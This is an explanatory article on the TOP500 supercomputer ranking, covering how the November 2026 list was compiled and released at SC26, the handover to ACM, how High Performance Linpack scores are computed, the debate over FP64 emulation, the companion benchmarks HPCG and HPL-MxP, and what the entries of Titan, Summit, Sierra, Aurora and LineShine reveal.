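# The TOP500 supercomputer ranking and its November release at the SC conference

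## How the November list is compiled and released at SC

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers in the world for which somebody has submitted a result. It appears every June and November and orders the machines by their speed at a single task, solving a very large system of linear equations. Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (2025), who compile the list, describe it in *TOP500 Supercomputers* as a "Who's Who" of high-performance computing (HPC), the field that builds and uses such machines. Conference speakers and journalists regularly cite it for figures on the growth of computing power.

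The November list comes out at SC, the International Conference for High Performance Computing, Networking, Storage, and Analysis, which meets in the United States. TOP500 releases its June list at ISC High Performance in Germany. SC26 (2026), the latest SC meeting, ran from November 15 to 20 in Chicago. TOP500 (2026) announced the 68th edition there on November 16, and LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, ranked first.

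The TOP500 measures speed in floating-point operations per second, or flop/s. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, a string of digits with an exponent, and an operation is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. The speeds of the largest machines are given in petaflop/s (10^15 flop/s) or exaflop/s (10^18 flop/s). The TOP500 accepts only FP64 arithmetic, in which each number takes up 64 bits and has about 16 decimal digits. Chips usually work faster with shorter numbers, so the speed a manufacturer quotes for AI work, often at 16 bits or fewer, is not comparable with a TOP500 score. Many of the ranked machines get most of their speed from accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do many simple calculations at once beside the main processor.

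Each entry lists two speeds, Rmax and Rpeak. Rmax is the machine's best speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), the program that solves the equations, and it alone determines the order of the list. Rpeak is the machine's theoretical speed if every arithmetic unit were always busy. For LineShine, the June 2026 data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) gives a clock rate of 1.55 GHz and an Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s, which is 128 operations per clock cycle for each of its 13,789,440 processor cores. Anyone with the chip's specifications could calculate Rpeak before the machine was switched on, but measuring Rmax requires a real run. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80% of Rpeak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

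### Origins and authors

In June 1993 Hans Werner Meuer and Erich Strohmaier, both at the University of Mannheim, drew up a list of the most powerful computers for a small conference there. The project's history, as printed by IT-Online, describes this list as a one-time exercise. That November they compiled a second one for SC93 in the United States. By TOP500's own account, they saw the lists' value only when they compared the two editions, and they kept going. The change between lists persuaded them more than the ranking itself did. For that reason, some of the submission rules still make most sense as ways to keep a set of statistics clean.

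Jack Dongarra and Horst Simon are also authors from the founding generation. Dongarra, of the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, collects the Linpack results. Simon is now at the research institute Adia Lab. Strohmaier still presents the analysis of each new edition.

Meuer died in 2014, and his family took over the project. His son Martin is co-managing director of ISC Group, the company that runs the ISC conference and that an older TOP500 notice calls the list's "promoter". The June 2026 data file lists Martin as first author, ahead of Strohmaier, Dongarra and Simon. So for twelve years, the people who ran the June conference also managed the ranking.

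### From submission to entry

The list is compiled from submissions. In its call for participation, TOP500 (2026) asks for the manufacturer, the type of computer, the customer's full name, the location and the year of installation or last major update. It also asks for the number of processors, the main memory and the field of application, which covers both the kind of customer (such as a university or company) and the typical work (such as geophysics or car design). Submitters enter these details through an account on the project's website and report their Linpack results to Dongarra.

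The deadline for new sites on the November list was 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on October 24. Machines had to be installed by November 1, which was also the last day to submit a better HPL result for a system already submitted. The list was published about two weeks later, but a supercomputer installed in the second week of November had to wait for the June edition.

A site can also submit an updated, better result for a machine that entered on an earlier list, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean there is a new machine. JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany, debuted below one exaflop/s. Its new result for the November 2025 list was 1.000184 exaflop/s, about 0.02% above the exascale threshold, which made it Europe's first exascale system.

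TOP500 checks its entries less thoroughly than the list's reputation might suggest. It compares different sources of information about the machines and draws a random sample, meant to be statistically representative, from the first 500 systems in its database. For each sampled system, it asks whoever supplied the information for a direct contact at the installation site who can confirm the details. This is a sensible way to estimate the reliability of the whole list, which is TOP500's stated purpose for it, but it does much less to verify any particular entry. For a machine outside the sample, TOP500 relies on the cross-checks and on the submitter's assurance that the information is correct "to the best of your knowledge". TOP500 also reserves the right to verify a Linpack result independently, and the run must follow fixed rules for its arithmetic.

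Other rules determine which machines count. Under one rule, systems at a manufacturer's own sites may account for no more than 5% of the total installed performance of its machines, with any rounding in the manufacturer's favor. A company whose machines total 400 petaflop/s, for example, may have about 20 petaflop/s of that at its own sites. TOP500 justifies the cap on the grounds that the list is used as a basis for statistics on the HPC market. Without the cap, a manufacturer could raise its apparent market share by installing computers at its own sites that nobody had bought.

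TOP500 also restricts the list to general-purpose systems, meaning machines that can solve a range of scientific problems. It disqualifies any system designed specifically for the Linpack problem or built mainly to achieve a high rank. A machine must also be persistent and available for use over an extended period. A cluster that a company assembled for a weekend to run HPL and then dismantled would not qualify, even if its submission were accurate. These conditions depend largely on the owner's intentions, which no benchmark measures. The TOP500 authors judge compliance themselves and can refuse an entry if they suspect a breach.

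### The embargo, the release and the session

Journalists receive the news release before the public, on condition that they hold their stories until an embargo ends. For the November 2026 list, TOP500 (2026) set the end of the embargo at 1 p.m. Chicago time on Monday, November 16, and warned that the content of the list could change until then. The Russian trade site ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) ("The most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise") is time-stamped 22:00 in Moscow, which is 1 p.m. in Chicago. It was fair to call the list boring, because the top ten had not changed since June and only 27 of the 500 systems were new.

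At recent SCs, the list came out a day before the session at which its authors discuss it. That session is a Birds of a Feather, where people with a common interest meet for short talks and open discussion. Glenn Lockwood, an HPC specialist at the data-storage company VAST Data, described the 2025 session as the place where the list was unveiled (Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*), but the ranking was already online by then. The release and the session are easier to confuse at ISC. For the June 2026 list, TOP500 (2026) scheduled an awards ceremony and Strohmaier's analysis between 10:30 and 11:15 on a Tuesday morning, and the embargo expired during that session, at 11:00 (TOP500 (2026)).

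The list is also available online, and part of the reason to release it at SC is the attention the conference brings. SC25 (2025) had more than 16,500 attendees and 524 exhibitors, and SC26 drew more than 23,000 people, according to Lockwood's *SC'26 recap* (2026). ISC had 4,035 in the same year. The SC26 exhibition opened on Tuesday, November 17, according to Baxtel's *SC26* (2026), so manufacturers already had their new ranks when the first visitors reached their stands.

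At the session, the list's authors interpret the rankings. Strohmaier and colleagues say that it typically covers the largest new systems, changes in technology and the market, and proposed changes to the TOP500 project. They also discuss results from related rankings, including the Green500, which orders machines by energy efficiency. The audience can then respond. The proposed changes are probably the most useful part for judging how far to trust the list, since they show which rules the authors find inadequate.

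Lockwood's notes from the 2025 session show how frank this can be. Strohmaier said that growth had slowed tremendously and that "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason for that". He also pointed out a loophole in the rules of HPL-MxP, a companion benchmark that permits lower-precision arithmetic. The Japanese institute AIST had run it once with 16-bit and once with 8-bit numbers, so its ABCI 3.0 machine held both sixth and tenth place. JUPITER got no time on stage, although it had just crossed the exaflop/s line, because it had debuted on an earlier list. These are one attendee's notes, and Lockwood has strong opinions about the ranking, but they record two admissions by Strohmaier that do not appear in the published table.

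### The move to ACM

The biggest news at that session was that the authors planned to hand the TOP500 to SIGHPC, the special interest group on high-performance computing of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Lockwood welcomed the plan. He thought three men had lacked the time and energy to keep the rules up to date with the hardware, and that a wider group might manage it.

The handover followed at ISC in June 2026. According to ISC High Performance's *ISC 2026 Concludes with Record Attendees and TOP500 Moves to ACM* (2026), a new steering committee oversees the transition and the new governance. Dongarra, Strohmaier and Simon sit on it with SIGHPC chair Christine Harvey and three newcomers: Satoshi Matsuoka, Wu Feng and Anders Jensen. A separate technical committee was to produce the list, starting with the November 2026 edition. Martin Meuer said the family had wanted an organization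 that "will not monetize the TOP500 project".

The change ties the list more closely to SC and less closely to the other conference where it is released. SIGHPC co-sponsors SC with a technical committee of the IEEE Computer Society, and SC26's Steering Committee includes two ACM staff members. Harvey is also on that committee, where her affiliation is NVIDIA, a maker of accelerators. She is one of the seven people who now oversee the list, and her employer has a commercial interest in the results, though nothing suggests that this has affected a ranking.

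It is unclear how complete the transfer is. The submission terms in the call for the 2026 lists name Prometeus GmbH as the operator of the TOP500 and do not mention ACM, while ISC High Performance's announcement of the handover does not mention Prometeus. Perhaps nobody has updated an old text, or perhaps Prometeus keeps the legal role while ACM's committees do the work. Everyone who enters a machine accepts the terms, which give Prometeus sole discretion over whether to include the machine and how to rank it. TOP500 and Prometeus may also remove an entry at any time, without notice or a reason. The terms exclude judicial review of all these decisions, so a site that lost its place in November 2026 had no appeal under them.

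## How High Performance Linpack produces a score

HPL solves a system of N linear equations with N unknowns, written Ax = b, where A is an N-by-N matrix of coefficients, b is a column of N known numbers and x is the column of unknowns. The matrix is dense, meaning hardly any of its entries are zero, and HPL fills it with random numbers between −1/2 and 1/2, so the solution itself has no practical use. The benchmark, which TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as "in some sense, an accident", began in 1979 as an appendix to the user's guide for Linpack, a library of Fortran routines. The appendix listed timings on 23 computers to help users estimate how long their own matrix problems would take.

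### Elimination with pivoting

HPL uses Gaussian elimination, which many people learn at school. Take two equations:

2x + 3y = 8
4x + 2y = 8

The program finds the largest coefficient of x, ignoring signs, and moves that equation to the top. Here 4 is larger than 2, so the equations swap places. The program then subtracts half of the new top equation from the other one, which removes x and leaves 2y = 4. So y is 2, and putting that into the top equation gives x = 1. With N equations, the program clears one column after another until the remaining coefficients form a triangle. It then works out the unknowns from last to first, which is called back-substitution.

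Clearing the columns is called LU factorization because it splits A (with its rows reordered) into two triangular matrices, L and U. L holds the multipliers, such as the 1/2 above, and U holds the coefficients left in the equations.

Swapping rows is called partial pivoting, and it matters because computers round numbers. Suppose the equations are 10^-20 x + y = 1 and x + y = 2, whose solution is very close to x = 1 and y = 1. Without a swap, the computer subtracts 10^20 times the first equation from the second. Because it keeps only about 16 digits, the second equation's original numbers are lost to rounding, and the computer gets y = 1 and x = 0. With the swap, it multiplies by 10^-20 instead and gets both unknowns right.

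The number of arithmetic operations is known before the program runs. When m rows remain to be cleared, the program does one multiplication and one subtraction for each of about m² coefficients. Summing 2m² for m from 1 to N gives about (2/3)N³ operations. Back-substitution adds only a multiple of N², which is negligible when N is in the millions. The score is this fixed count divided by the running time.

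### A run from start to finish

*HPL* (Petitet, Whaley and colleagues, 2018) provides a free version of the program, but a site may replace the factorization and the solver with its own faster code. It may also choose any N. Each FP64 number takes 8 bytes, so the matrix needs 8N² bytes. TOP500 suggests filling about 80% of the machine's memory, since the operating system needs some of the rest. If N is too large, the machine starts moving data between memory and disk, and the speed drops.

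A large N raises the score because the arithmetic grows faster than the data. Doubling N requires eight times as many operations on only four times as many numbers, so the machine spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese machine that led the list from 2002 to 2004, reached 35,610 gigaflop/s (billions of flop/s) with N = 1,041,216. It reached half that speed with N = 265,408, about a quarter as large.

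The list has a field for the problem size at which a system reaches half its maximum measured speed, but LineShine's figure was probably calculated rather than measured. Meuer and colleagues give 29,880,729, which is LineShine's N of 37,647,359 divided by the cube root of 2, to the nearest whole number. A problem of that size needs half the operations, which is not the same as running at half the speed. The figure doesn't affect the ranking, but it shows that a wrong number can get through the checks on the most prominent entry.

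The operator then chooses a block size, usually between 32 and 256, and a grid of processes, which are copies of the program running in parallel. HPL cuts the matrix into square blocks and assigns them to the processes in rotation across the grid. If each process held one large section of the matrix, some would run out of work early, because the part still to be solved shrinks toward the bottom right. The grid should be roughly square on most networks.

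Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* describes the main loop. One column of processes eliminates within a panel, a strip of columns one block wide, finding the pivots as it goes. Those processes send the finished panel to the others. Every process then updates its share of the remaining matrix by subtracting the product of the panel and the matching row strip. Since the next update can't start without the next panel, HPL can prepare that panel while the current update is still running.

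The update is a matrix multiplication, and it accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic. With a block size of 192 and N around 100,000, everything else is roughly 0.3% of the operations. Matrix multiplication also suits modern chips because they can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. LineShine has about 1.5 petabytes of fast memory (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*), enough for only a small part of its matrix. The rest was in slower memory, but the machine still ran at 80% of its theoretical speed. On HPCG, a companion benchmark limited mostly by memory speed, its score was about 1% of its HPL score.

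After back-substitution, HPL checks the solution. It generates A and b again, because the elimination has overwritten them, and calculates the scaled residual:

‖Ax − b‖ / (ε × (‖A‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × N)

The double bars denote a measure of size, and ε is the relative rounding error of FP64, about 10^-16. The numerator is the largest error found by putting the computed x back into the equations. The denominator is roughly the error that ordinary rounding could explain. *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (Luszczek, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) states that the result must be below 16 for a valid run.

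### Working out a score

*HPL rules and validation*, the rules for a student competition at SC23, includes sample output from a small run with N = 102,144, a block size of 192 and 64 processes in an 8-by-8 grid. The matrix takes up 83 gigabytes. The operation count is 2/3 × 102,144³, or about 7.105 × 10^14, and the run took 514.92 seconds. Dividing the operation count by the time gives 1.380 × 10^12 flop/s, which matches the 1,380 gigaflop/s that HPL printed. The residual was 0.002, far below the limit.

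Nobody has to report a run's time, so LineShine's has to be calculated from its published score of 2.198 exaflop/s and its matrix size, N = 37,647,359. A problem of that size requires about 3.56 × 10^22 operations, which take about 16,200 seconds, or 4.5 hours, at that speed. At the listed power of 42 megawatts, such a run would use about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity. The matrix takes up 8N² bytes, or about 11.3 petabytes. Dongarra puts the machine's total memory at roughly 13 petabytes, so the matrix filled between 80% and 90% of it, depending on whether his gigabytes are binary or decimal.

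JUPITER's known running time provides a check on the method. For its N of 22,536,192 and score of 1.000184 exaflop/s, the same formula gives 2 hours and 7 minutes, which matches the duration Lockwood reports.

HPL efficiency is the share of Rpeak that a machine reaches, which is 80% for LineShine. It depends on the network, software and tuning effort, so it can differ a lot between machines with the same accelerator. ABCI 3.0 and Maximus-02, a machine in Buffalo, New York, both use NVIDIA's H200, but in the June 2026 data ABCI 3.0 reached 80% of its Rpeak and Maximus-02 only 45%. Part of the gap arises because Maximus-02's Rpeak per listed core is about a fifth higher, but its measured speed per core was also about 30% lower.

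### What a record run says about everyday use

JUPITER's run used all 5,884 of its nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. Lockwood points out that scientific programs are unlikely to use every node, since a large machine in daily service usually has at least one that has failed. JUPITER exceeded one exaflop/s by 184 teraflop/s, and each node contributed about 170 teraflop/s, so two failed nodes would probably have put its score below one exaflop/s.

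The machine had hardly changed since its debut in June 2025. Its June run used 4,650 nodes, 79% of the system, and took 1 hour and 47 minutes, according to Lockwood. It achieved 170.6 teraflop/s per node, slightly more than the later run. Practically all the improvement came from using more nodes.

Even showcase applications tend to use less than the full machine. Dongarra's report on LineShine describes a drug-screening project that used 20,480 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes and a simulation of a human-scale brain that used 18,432. The brain simulation ran at 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1% of the HPL score. Simulating signals between neurons involves a lot of data movement and relatively little multiplication, so flop/s is a poor measure of the simulation's progress. An HPL score is better evidence that thousands of nodes can work together for several hours than of the speed a typical user will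 get.

### The rules on arithmetic

TOP500 requires LU factorization with partial pivoting, using 2/3 N³ double-precision (FP64) operations plus terms of order N². It rules out three shortcuts by name. The residual test alone wouldn't exclude them, because all three can produce an acceptable solution.

Strassen's method multiplies two matrices, each cut into four blocks, using seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Because the score assumes the standard count, a site that applied the method once could do about an eighth less multiplication and still get credit for all of it. That would raise its score by up to 14% on the same hardware, and repeating the method inside each block would raise it further. TOP500 also notes that the numerical error can be 10 to 100 times larger than with the usual method.

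Another method is to solve the equations in low precision and then refine the answer. The computer quickly finds a rough x, uses FP64 to measure how far x is from solving the equations, and solves for a correction, repeating the last two steps until the error is small enough. TOP500 reserves this method for the companion benchmark HPL-MxP, on which LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its HPL score.

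The last of the three banned methods is emulation, in which software builds FP64 results out of integer arithmetic. This ban is the most controversial because manufacturers are now designing their chips around low-precision arithmetic for AI.

### The dispute over emulation

The usual technique is the Ozaki scheme, and decimal multiplication shows how it works. Hardware that can only multiply two-digit numbers can still multiply 1,234 by 5,678 if the numbers are split into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. It calculates 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78, shifts each result to its proper place and adds them up to get the exact answer, 7,006,652. Leaving out 34 × 78, the least important product, gives 7,004,000, which is close and takes less work.

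*Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic* (Abdelfattah, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to multiply FP64 matrices using 8-bit integers (INT8). The software assigns one scale to each row of the first matrix and one to each column of the second. It then cuts the numbers into slices that fit in INT8, multiplies the slices exactly and adds up the results in floating point. Using more slices improves accuracy but requires more multiplications. With seven slices and the least important products left out, one FP64 matrix multiplication becomes 28 integer ones.

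Whether emulating FP64 with INT8 operations pays off depends on the chip. Luszczek and colleagues put NVIDIA's Hopper generation at over 50 teraflop/s in FP64 and over 1,500 trillion INT8 operations per second, a ratio of about 30. Since emulation needs 28 INT8 multiplications to replace one in FP64, it gains almost nothing on Hopper. In the newer Blackwell generation, FP64 speed fell to 40 teraflop/s while INT8 rose to nearly 5,000 trillion operations per second, a ratio of well over 100. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, by Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), reports matrix multiplications up to 2.3 times faster than native FP64 on a Blackwell GB200.

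Lockwood thinks the ban makes little sense on such hardware, since the Ozaki scheme can reach the same accuracy much faster. For HPL's own matrices, the evidence mostly supports him. Luszczek and colleagues tested emulation inside HPL's LU factorization and found that the random matrices caused few problems. The result passed the residual test with seven slices but not with six.

Other matrices are harder for the Ozaki scheme because a whole row or column shares one scale, whereas FP64 gives every number its own exponent. If a row contains both 5,000,000 and 0.00125, and the software keeps eight digits counted from the top of the larger number, the smaller one becomes zero. Abdelfattah and colleagues, including TOP500 co-author Dongarra, show that the method can become inaccurate or need very many slices when the entries in a row or column differ this much in size.

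Luszczek and colleagues built matrices to trigger the problem. On one with 256 equations, emulation with six slices failed with a residual of 39, while seven slices passed with 0.32. Native FP64 gave 0.0002, which emulation needed nine slices to match. With other settings, even seven slices failed.

Schwarz and colleagues accept that emulation with a fixed number of slices is unsafe for general use. Their software first inspects the matrices, estimates how many bits it needs, and switches to native FP64 when emulation would be inaccurate or slow. These checks add less than 10% to the running time. The slices also take up memory, and Lockwood says in *Ozaki scheme* that this is why AMD, NVIDIA's competitor, is less enthusiastic about emulation.

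TOP500 says it bans emulation from HPL to keep the numbers comparable across all computers. This is a stronger reason than accuracy, which is a fairly weak one because HPL's matrices are easy and a bad solution fails the test anyway. Emulation speeds up matrix multiplication but not the rest of a scientific program, so a chip with very little FP64 hardware could get a high score and still run many FP64 programs slowly. HPL is already a poor guide to those programs, as the brain simulation shows, and emulation would make it worse. The ban also means that a score from 2026 measures roughly the same thing as a score from 1993. The drawback is that the list measures a part of the chip that some manufacturers no longer prioritize, so a new accelerator can score lower than an older one even if it is faster for its owners' work.

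The ban is hard to enforce because TOP500 can't tell from a passing residual which arithmetic produced it, so it has to rely largely on what submitters report. NVIDIA's version of HPL includes INT8 emulation as an option, with a default setting that works out to seven slices, according to documentation quoted in *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Luszczek and colleagues suggest that their harder matrices could be used to detect emulation. These matrices wouldn't make software with NVIDIA's safeguards produce a wrong answer, but they could force it to use more slices or native FP64, which would remove much of the incentive to cheat.

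The ban's wording is also becoming outdated. It refers to integer arithmetic, but NVIDIA has sharply reduced INT8 speed in its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin chips. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) therefore adapts the method to 8-bit floating-point numbers. The ban on integer emulation doesn't literally cover that version, although the requirement for 2/3 N³ double-precision operations presumably still does.

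## What the entries of Titan, Summit, Sierra and Aurora show

Each row of the TOP500 lists a machine's rank, number of cores, Rmax, Rpeak and usually its power consumption. The row doesn't show whether the machine was finished when it ran HPL, how many of its nodes took part or which chips did the calculations. For well-known machines, earlier editions of the list and the owner's publications often include these details. Titan, Summit, Sierra and Aurora each held first or second place on a November list. All four went to US Department of Energy laboratories: Titan and Summit to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Sierra to Lawrence Livermore in California and Aurora to Argonne in Illinois.

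### Titan's GPUs

Titan took first place at SC12 with 17.59 petaflop/s, about 65% of its Rpeak, according to TOP500's *November 2012* (2012). Lawrence Livermore's Sequoia came second with 16.32 petaflop/s. Sequoia had almost three times as many cores as Titan, but the two counts aren't comparable because Titan's includes GPUs. TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2012* describes 18,688 nodes, each with a 16-core main processor and one NVIDIA GPU. The main processors make up 299,008 of Titan's 560,640 listed cores, so each GPU must count as 14 cores. *'World's Fastest Supercomputer' Crowned in US* attributes about 90% of Titan's performance to the GPUs.

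Seven months later, Titan was the main example in a critique of HPL that came partly from inside the TOP500. Dongarra and Heroux (2013) wrote in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* that all the data and floating-point arithmetic in Titan's HPL run were on the GPUs, with the main processors in a supporting role. Scientific programs newly moved to Titan usually ran on the main processors and handed selected calculations to the GPUs, so Titan's score came from chips that many of its users' programs barely used at first.

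The matrix must also have been small for such a large machine. Each node had 32 gigabytes of memory for its main processor and 6 for its GPU, so a matrix held entirely on the GPUs could fill at most 16% of the machine's total memory. That limits N to about 3.7 million. At 17.59 petaflop/s, a problem of that size takes just over half an hour, compared with about 4.5 hours for LineShine's run.

Dongarra and Heroux thought the problem went beyond one machine. In the early 1990s, HPL had ranked computers in much the same order as full-scale applications did. By 2013 the link had weakened, especially for programs that solve differential equations, such as simulations of heat or airflow. These programs do little arithmetic on each number they fetch and often read memory in an irregular order. GPUs are extremely good at HPL's matrix multiplications but much worse at this kind of work. Dongarra and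 Heroux warned that the quickest way to reach an exaflop/s on HPL might be a design "very unattractive for our real applications", and they proposed HPCG as a second ranking.

### Sparse matrices and HPCG

HPCG also solves a system of linear equations, but its matrix is sparse, meaning nearly all the entries are zero. Suppose an engineer wants the temperature at a million points inside a block of metal. Each point exchanges heat directly only with its neighbors, so its equation has a couple of dozen nonzero coefficients instead of a million. The program stores only these, along with their positions in the matrix. HPCG's matrix has about 25 nonzero entries in each row.

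The method, called conjugate gradients, starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly. At each step the program multiplies the matrix by a column of numbers and adds up results from every part of the machine. It also runs a preconditioner, a rough solution of the equations that reduces the number of steps. In HPCG's preconditioner, the new value for one point depends on the values just calculated for its neighbors, which makes the work hard to divide among thousands of processors.

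Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and the chip, largely determines the speed. A chip that can do 50 trillion FP64 operations per second and read 4 trillion bytes per second can read 500 billion 8-byte coefficients each second. It does one multiplication and one addition with each, so it performs one trillion operations per second, or 2% of its arithmetic peak. Reading the positions of the coefficients slows it further.

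HPCG's rules are meant to keep the test close to real use. Sites must use FP64 throughout and may not compress the matrix or store it in a format that suits only HPCG's pattern of zeros. An official run must normally last at least 30 minutes and use a problem that fills at least a quarter of main memory.

The following scores come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), the June 2026 edition. The last column is the HPCG score divided by Rmax.

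| Machine | TOP500 rank | Rmax (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG / Rmax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LineShine | 1 | 2,198.40 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2 | 1,809.00 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 9 | 442.01 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 3 | 1,353.00 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| HPC7 | 6 | 571.50 | 5.95 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 4 | 1,012.00 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| CHIE-4 | 21 | 135.40 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

Fugaku, a Japanese machine without GPUs, has less than a quarter of El Capitan's HPL score but comes within 10% of it on HPCG. It led the HPCG ranking from June 2020 until El Capitan overtook it in June 2025, although it had lost first place on the main list in 2022. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, ranks 21st on HPL. Switzerland's Alps has more than three times its HPL score, but CHIE-4 beats it on HPCG. CHIE-4 uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which have relatively little FP64 hardware. That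 holds down its HPL score but matters much less on HPCG, where the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

Aurora's 0.6% is misleading because the HPCG run used only about 40% of the machine. TOP500's *HPCG* (2024) noted this and said that the Aurora team planned a full run for the next list. Two years later the score was the same, but the note was gone and the table still showed the core count of the whole machine. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne’s Aurora supercomputer breaks exascale barrier* (2024) reports that Aurora used 4,096 nodes for HPCG and 9,230 for HPL, which allows a fairer comparison. Per node, Aurora's HPCG speed was about 1.25% of its HPL speed, a slightly higher share than LineShine's or Frontier's. If all 10,624 nodes worked at the same rate, Aurora would score about 14.6 petaflop/s and pass Frontier, though a run that large would likely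 lose some speed.

HPCG is no better than HPL as a single measure of a computer. A program that does a lot of dense matrix arithmetic will run far faster than the computer's HPCG score suggests. The HPCG ranking is also incomplete. As of June 2026, JUPITER, fifth on the main list, had no HPCG result.

### Summit and Sierra after six months

Summit first appeared at ISC rather than SC. TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) ranks Summit first at 122.3 petaflop/s, China's Sunway TaihuLight second at 93.0, and Sierra third at 71.6. IBM built both American machines from similar parts. Each node has two Power9 processors, plus six NVIDIA V100 GPUs in Summit or four in Sierra.

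At SC18 that November, Summit kept first place with 143.5 petaflop/s and Sierra moved up to second with 94.64, according to TOP500's *November 2018* (2018). Together they gained 44 petaflop/s over their previous scores, about two and a half times Titan's score, but very little of the gain came from new hardware. Summit's score rose by 17% while its listed cores rose by 5%, the equivalent of 220 nodes. Sierra's score rose by 32% with the same number of listed cores.

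The Department of Energy's *Two DOE Supercomputers Top List of World's Fastest* (2018) explains that staff were still commissioning both machines in June, so they were running below full capability. It's unclear whether all of Sierra's nodes ran slowly in June or some weren't used in the test, because the listed core count can include unused nodes. Either way, a better measurement of the existing machine put Sierra less than 2% ahead of TaihuLight.

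TOP500's *Highlights* (2018) reports that Summit and Sierra held the top two HPCG places in June 2018, five months before Sierra passed TaihuLight to take second place on HPL. They were also first and second on both tests in November 2019, when TOP500 noted that no other machine had reached one petaflop/s on HPCG. The high HPL rankings of these two machines therefore did not conceal a weakness in memory.

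### Summit's Tensor Cores and HPL-MxP

Summit's V100 GPUs also contain Tensor Cores, units that quickly multiply small blocks of low-precision numbers. HPL can't use them because it requires FP64. Dongarra and two colleagues therefore proposed a companion test in 2019, then called HPL-AI and now HPL-MxP. It allows the low-precision factorization and refinement that HPL's rules forbid.

Summit scored 450 petaflop/s on its first attempt at the HPL-MxP benchmark (then called HPL-AI) in 2019, 550 in 2020 and 1.15 exaflop/s in 2021, according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Summit scores well in HPL-AI* (2021). The 2021 result was nearly eight times its best HPL score of 148.6 petaflop/s, but Oak Ridge noted that Summit had not become an exascale machine. Most of the rise after 2019 came from better software, including a faster way to send data between nodes, so an early HPL-MxP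 score may mostly reflect how much work programmers have done.

HPL-MxP scores are also easy to misread, because the benchmark divides HPL's usual operation count by the running time even though the machine does most of that arithmetic in low precision. Lockwood describes the score as the FP64 speed a machine would have needed to solve the problem in the same time. The problem is easier than HPL's because HPL-MxP generates matrices that don't need pivoting, which makes low precision safer and reduces communication between nodes.

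In a large run, almost all the time goes to the low-precision factorization rather than the refinement, so going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can roughly double the score without making the final answer any more accurate. Sites began to submit 8-bit results around SC25, and the scores in the ranking were no longer comparable. Lockwood reports that the rules now require at least 16 bits.

This was a sensible fix, but a high HPL-MxP rank still depends mostly on fast 16-bit multiplication. In November 2024 Aurora led HPL-MxP with 11.6 exaflop/s, ahead of Frontier's 11.4, although Frontier's HPL score was a third higher (TOP500's *Highlights* (2024)). In June 2026 LineShine was first on the other two tests but fourth on HPL-MxP. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) links the lower rank to its lack of accelerators. CHIE-4 was fifth on HPL-MxP at SC25 with 3.3 exaflop/s, about 24 times its HPL score. TOP500's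 *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) doesn't give the precision of that run, so part of the ratio may come from 8-bit arithmetic.

HPL-MxP uses the same low-precision units as AI programs, but it solves linear equations and doesn't train or run a model, so Argonne was generous in calling it "a measure of AI performance" when Aurora took first place there in 2024. The test is also a poor guide to how much low precision can speed up sparse problems. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (Kashi, Koukpaizan and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup of only 1.6 on an exascale machine from mixing 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, whereas Frontier's HPL-MxP score was 8.4 times its HPL score. Sparse calculations spend much of their time waiting for memory, and a 32-bit number takes half as long to fetch as a 64-bit one, so a gain much above two was unlikely.

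### Aurora's missing nodes

Aurora entered the list at SC23 in second place with 585.34 petaflop/s, measured on half of the planned machine (TOP500's *November 2023* (2023)). In May 2024, Argonne announced at ISC that Aurora had reached 1.012 exaflop/s using 9,230 of its 10,624 nodes, or 87%.

Aurora's 2024 entry lists 9,264,128 cores, which is exactly 872 for each of its 10,624 nodes, so it includes about 1,400 nodes that were not used in the HPL run. If the listed Rpeak of 1.980 exaflop/s also covers the whole machine, the resulting HPL efficiency of 51% understates that of the nodes used, which was about 59%. At 872 cores per node, the 2023 entry would cover 5,439 nodes. Aurora's speed per node was 107.6 teraflop/s in 2023 and 109.6 in 2024, so nearly all the improvement came from adding nodes.

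TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) for the June edition called Aurora's new score preliminary, as did the November edition. In its June 2025 announcement, TOP500 no longer called the score preliminary, but it was still 1.012 exaflop/s, and it hadn't changed a year later. Aurora fell from second place to fourth, where it remained in November 2026 (Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026)). The missing nodes don't explain the fall, because at the same speed per node, all 10,624 would give about 1.16 exaflop/s, still below Frontier's 1.353 and above JUPITER's 1.000.

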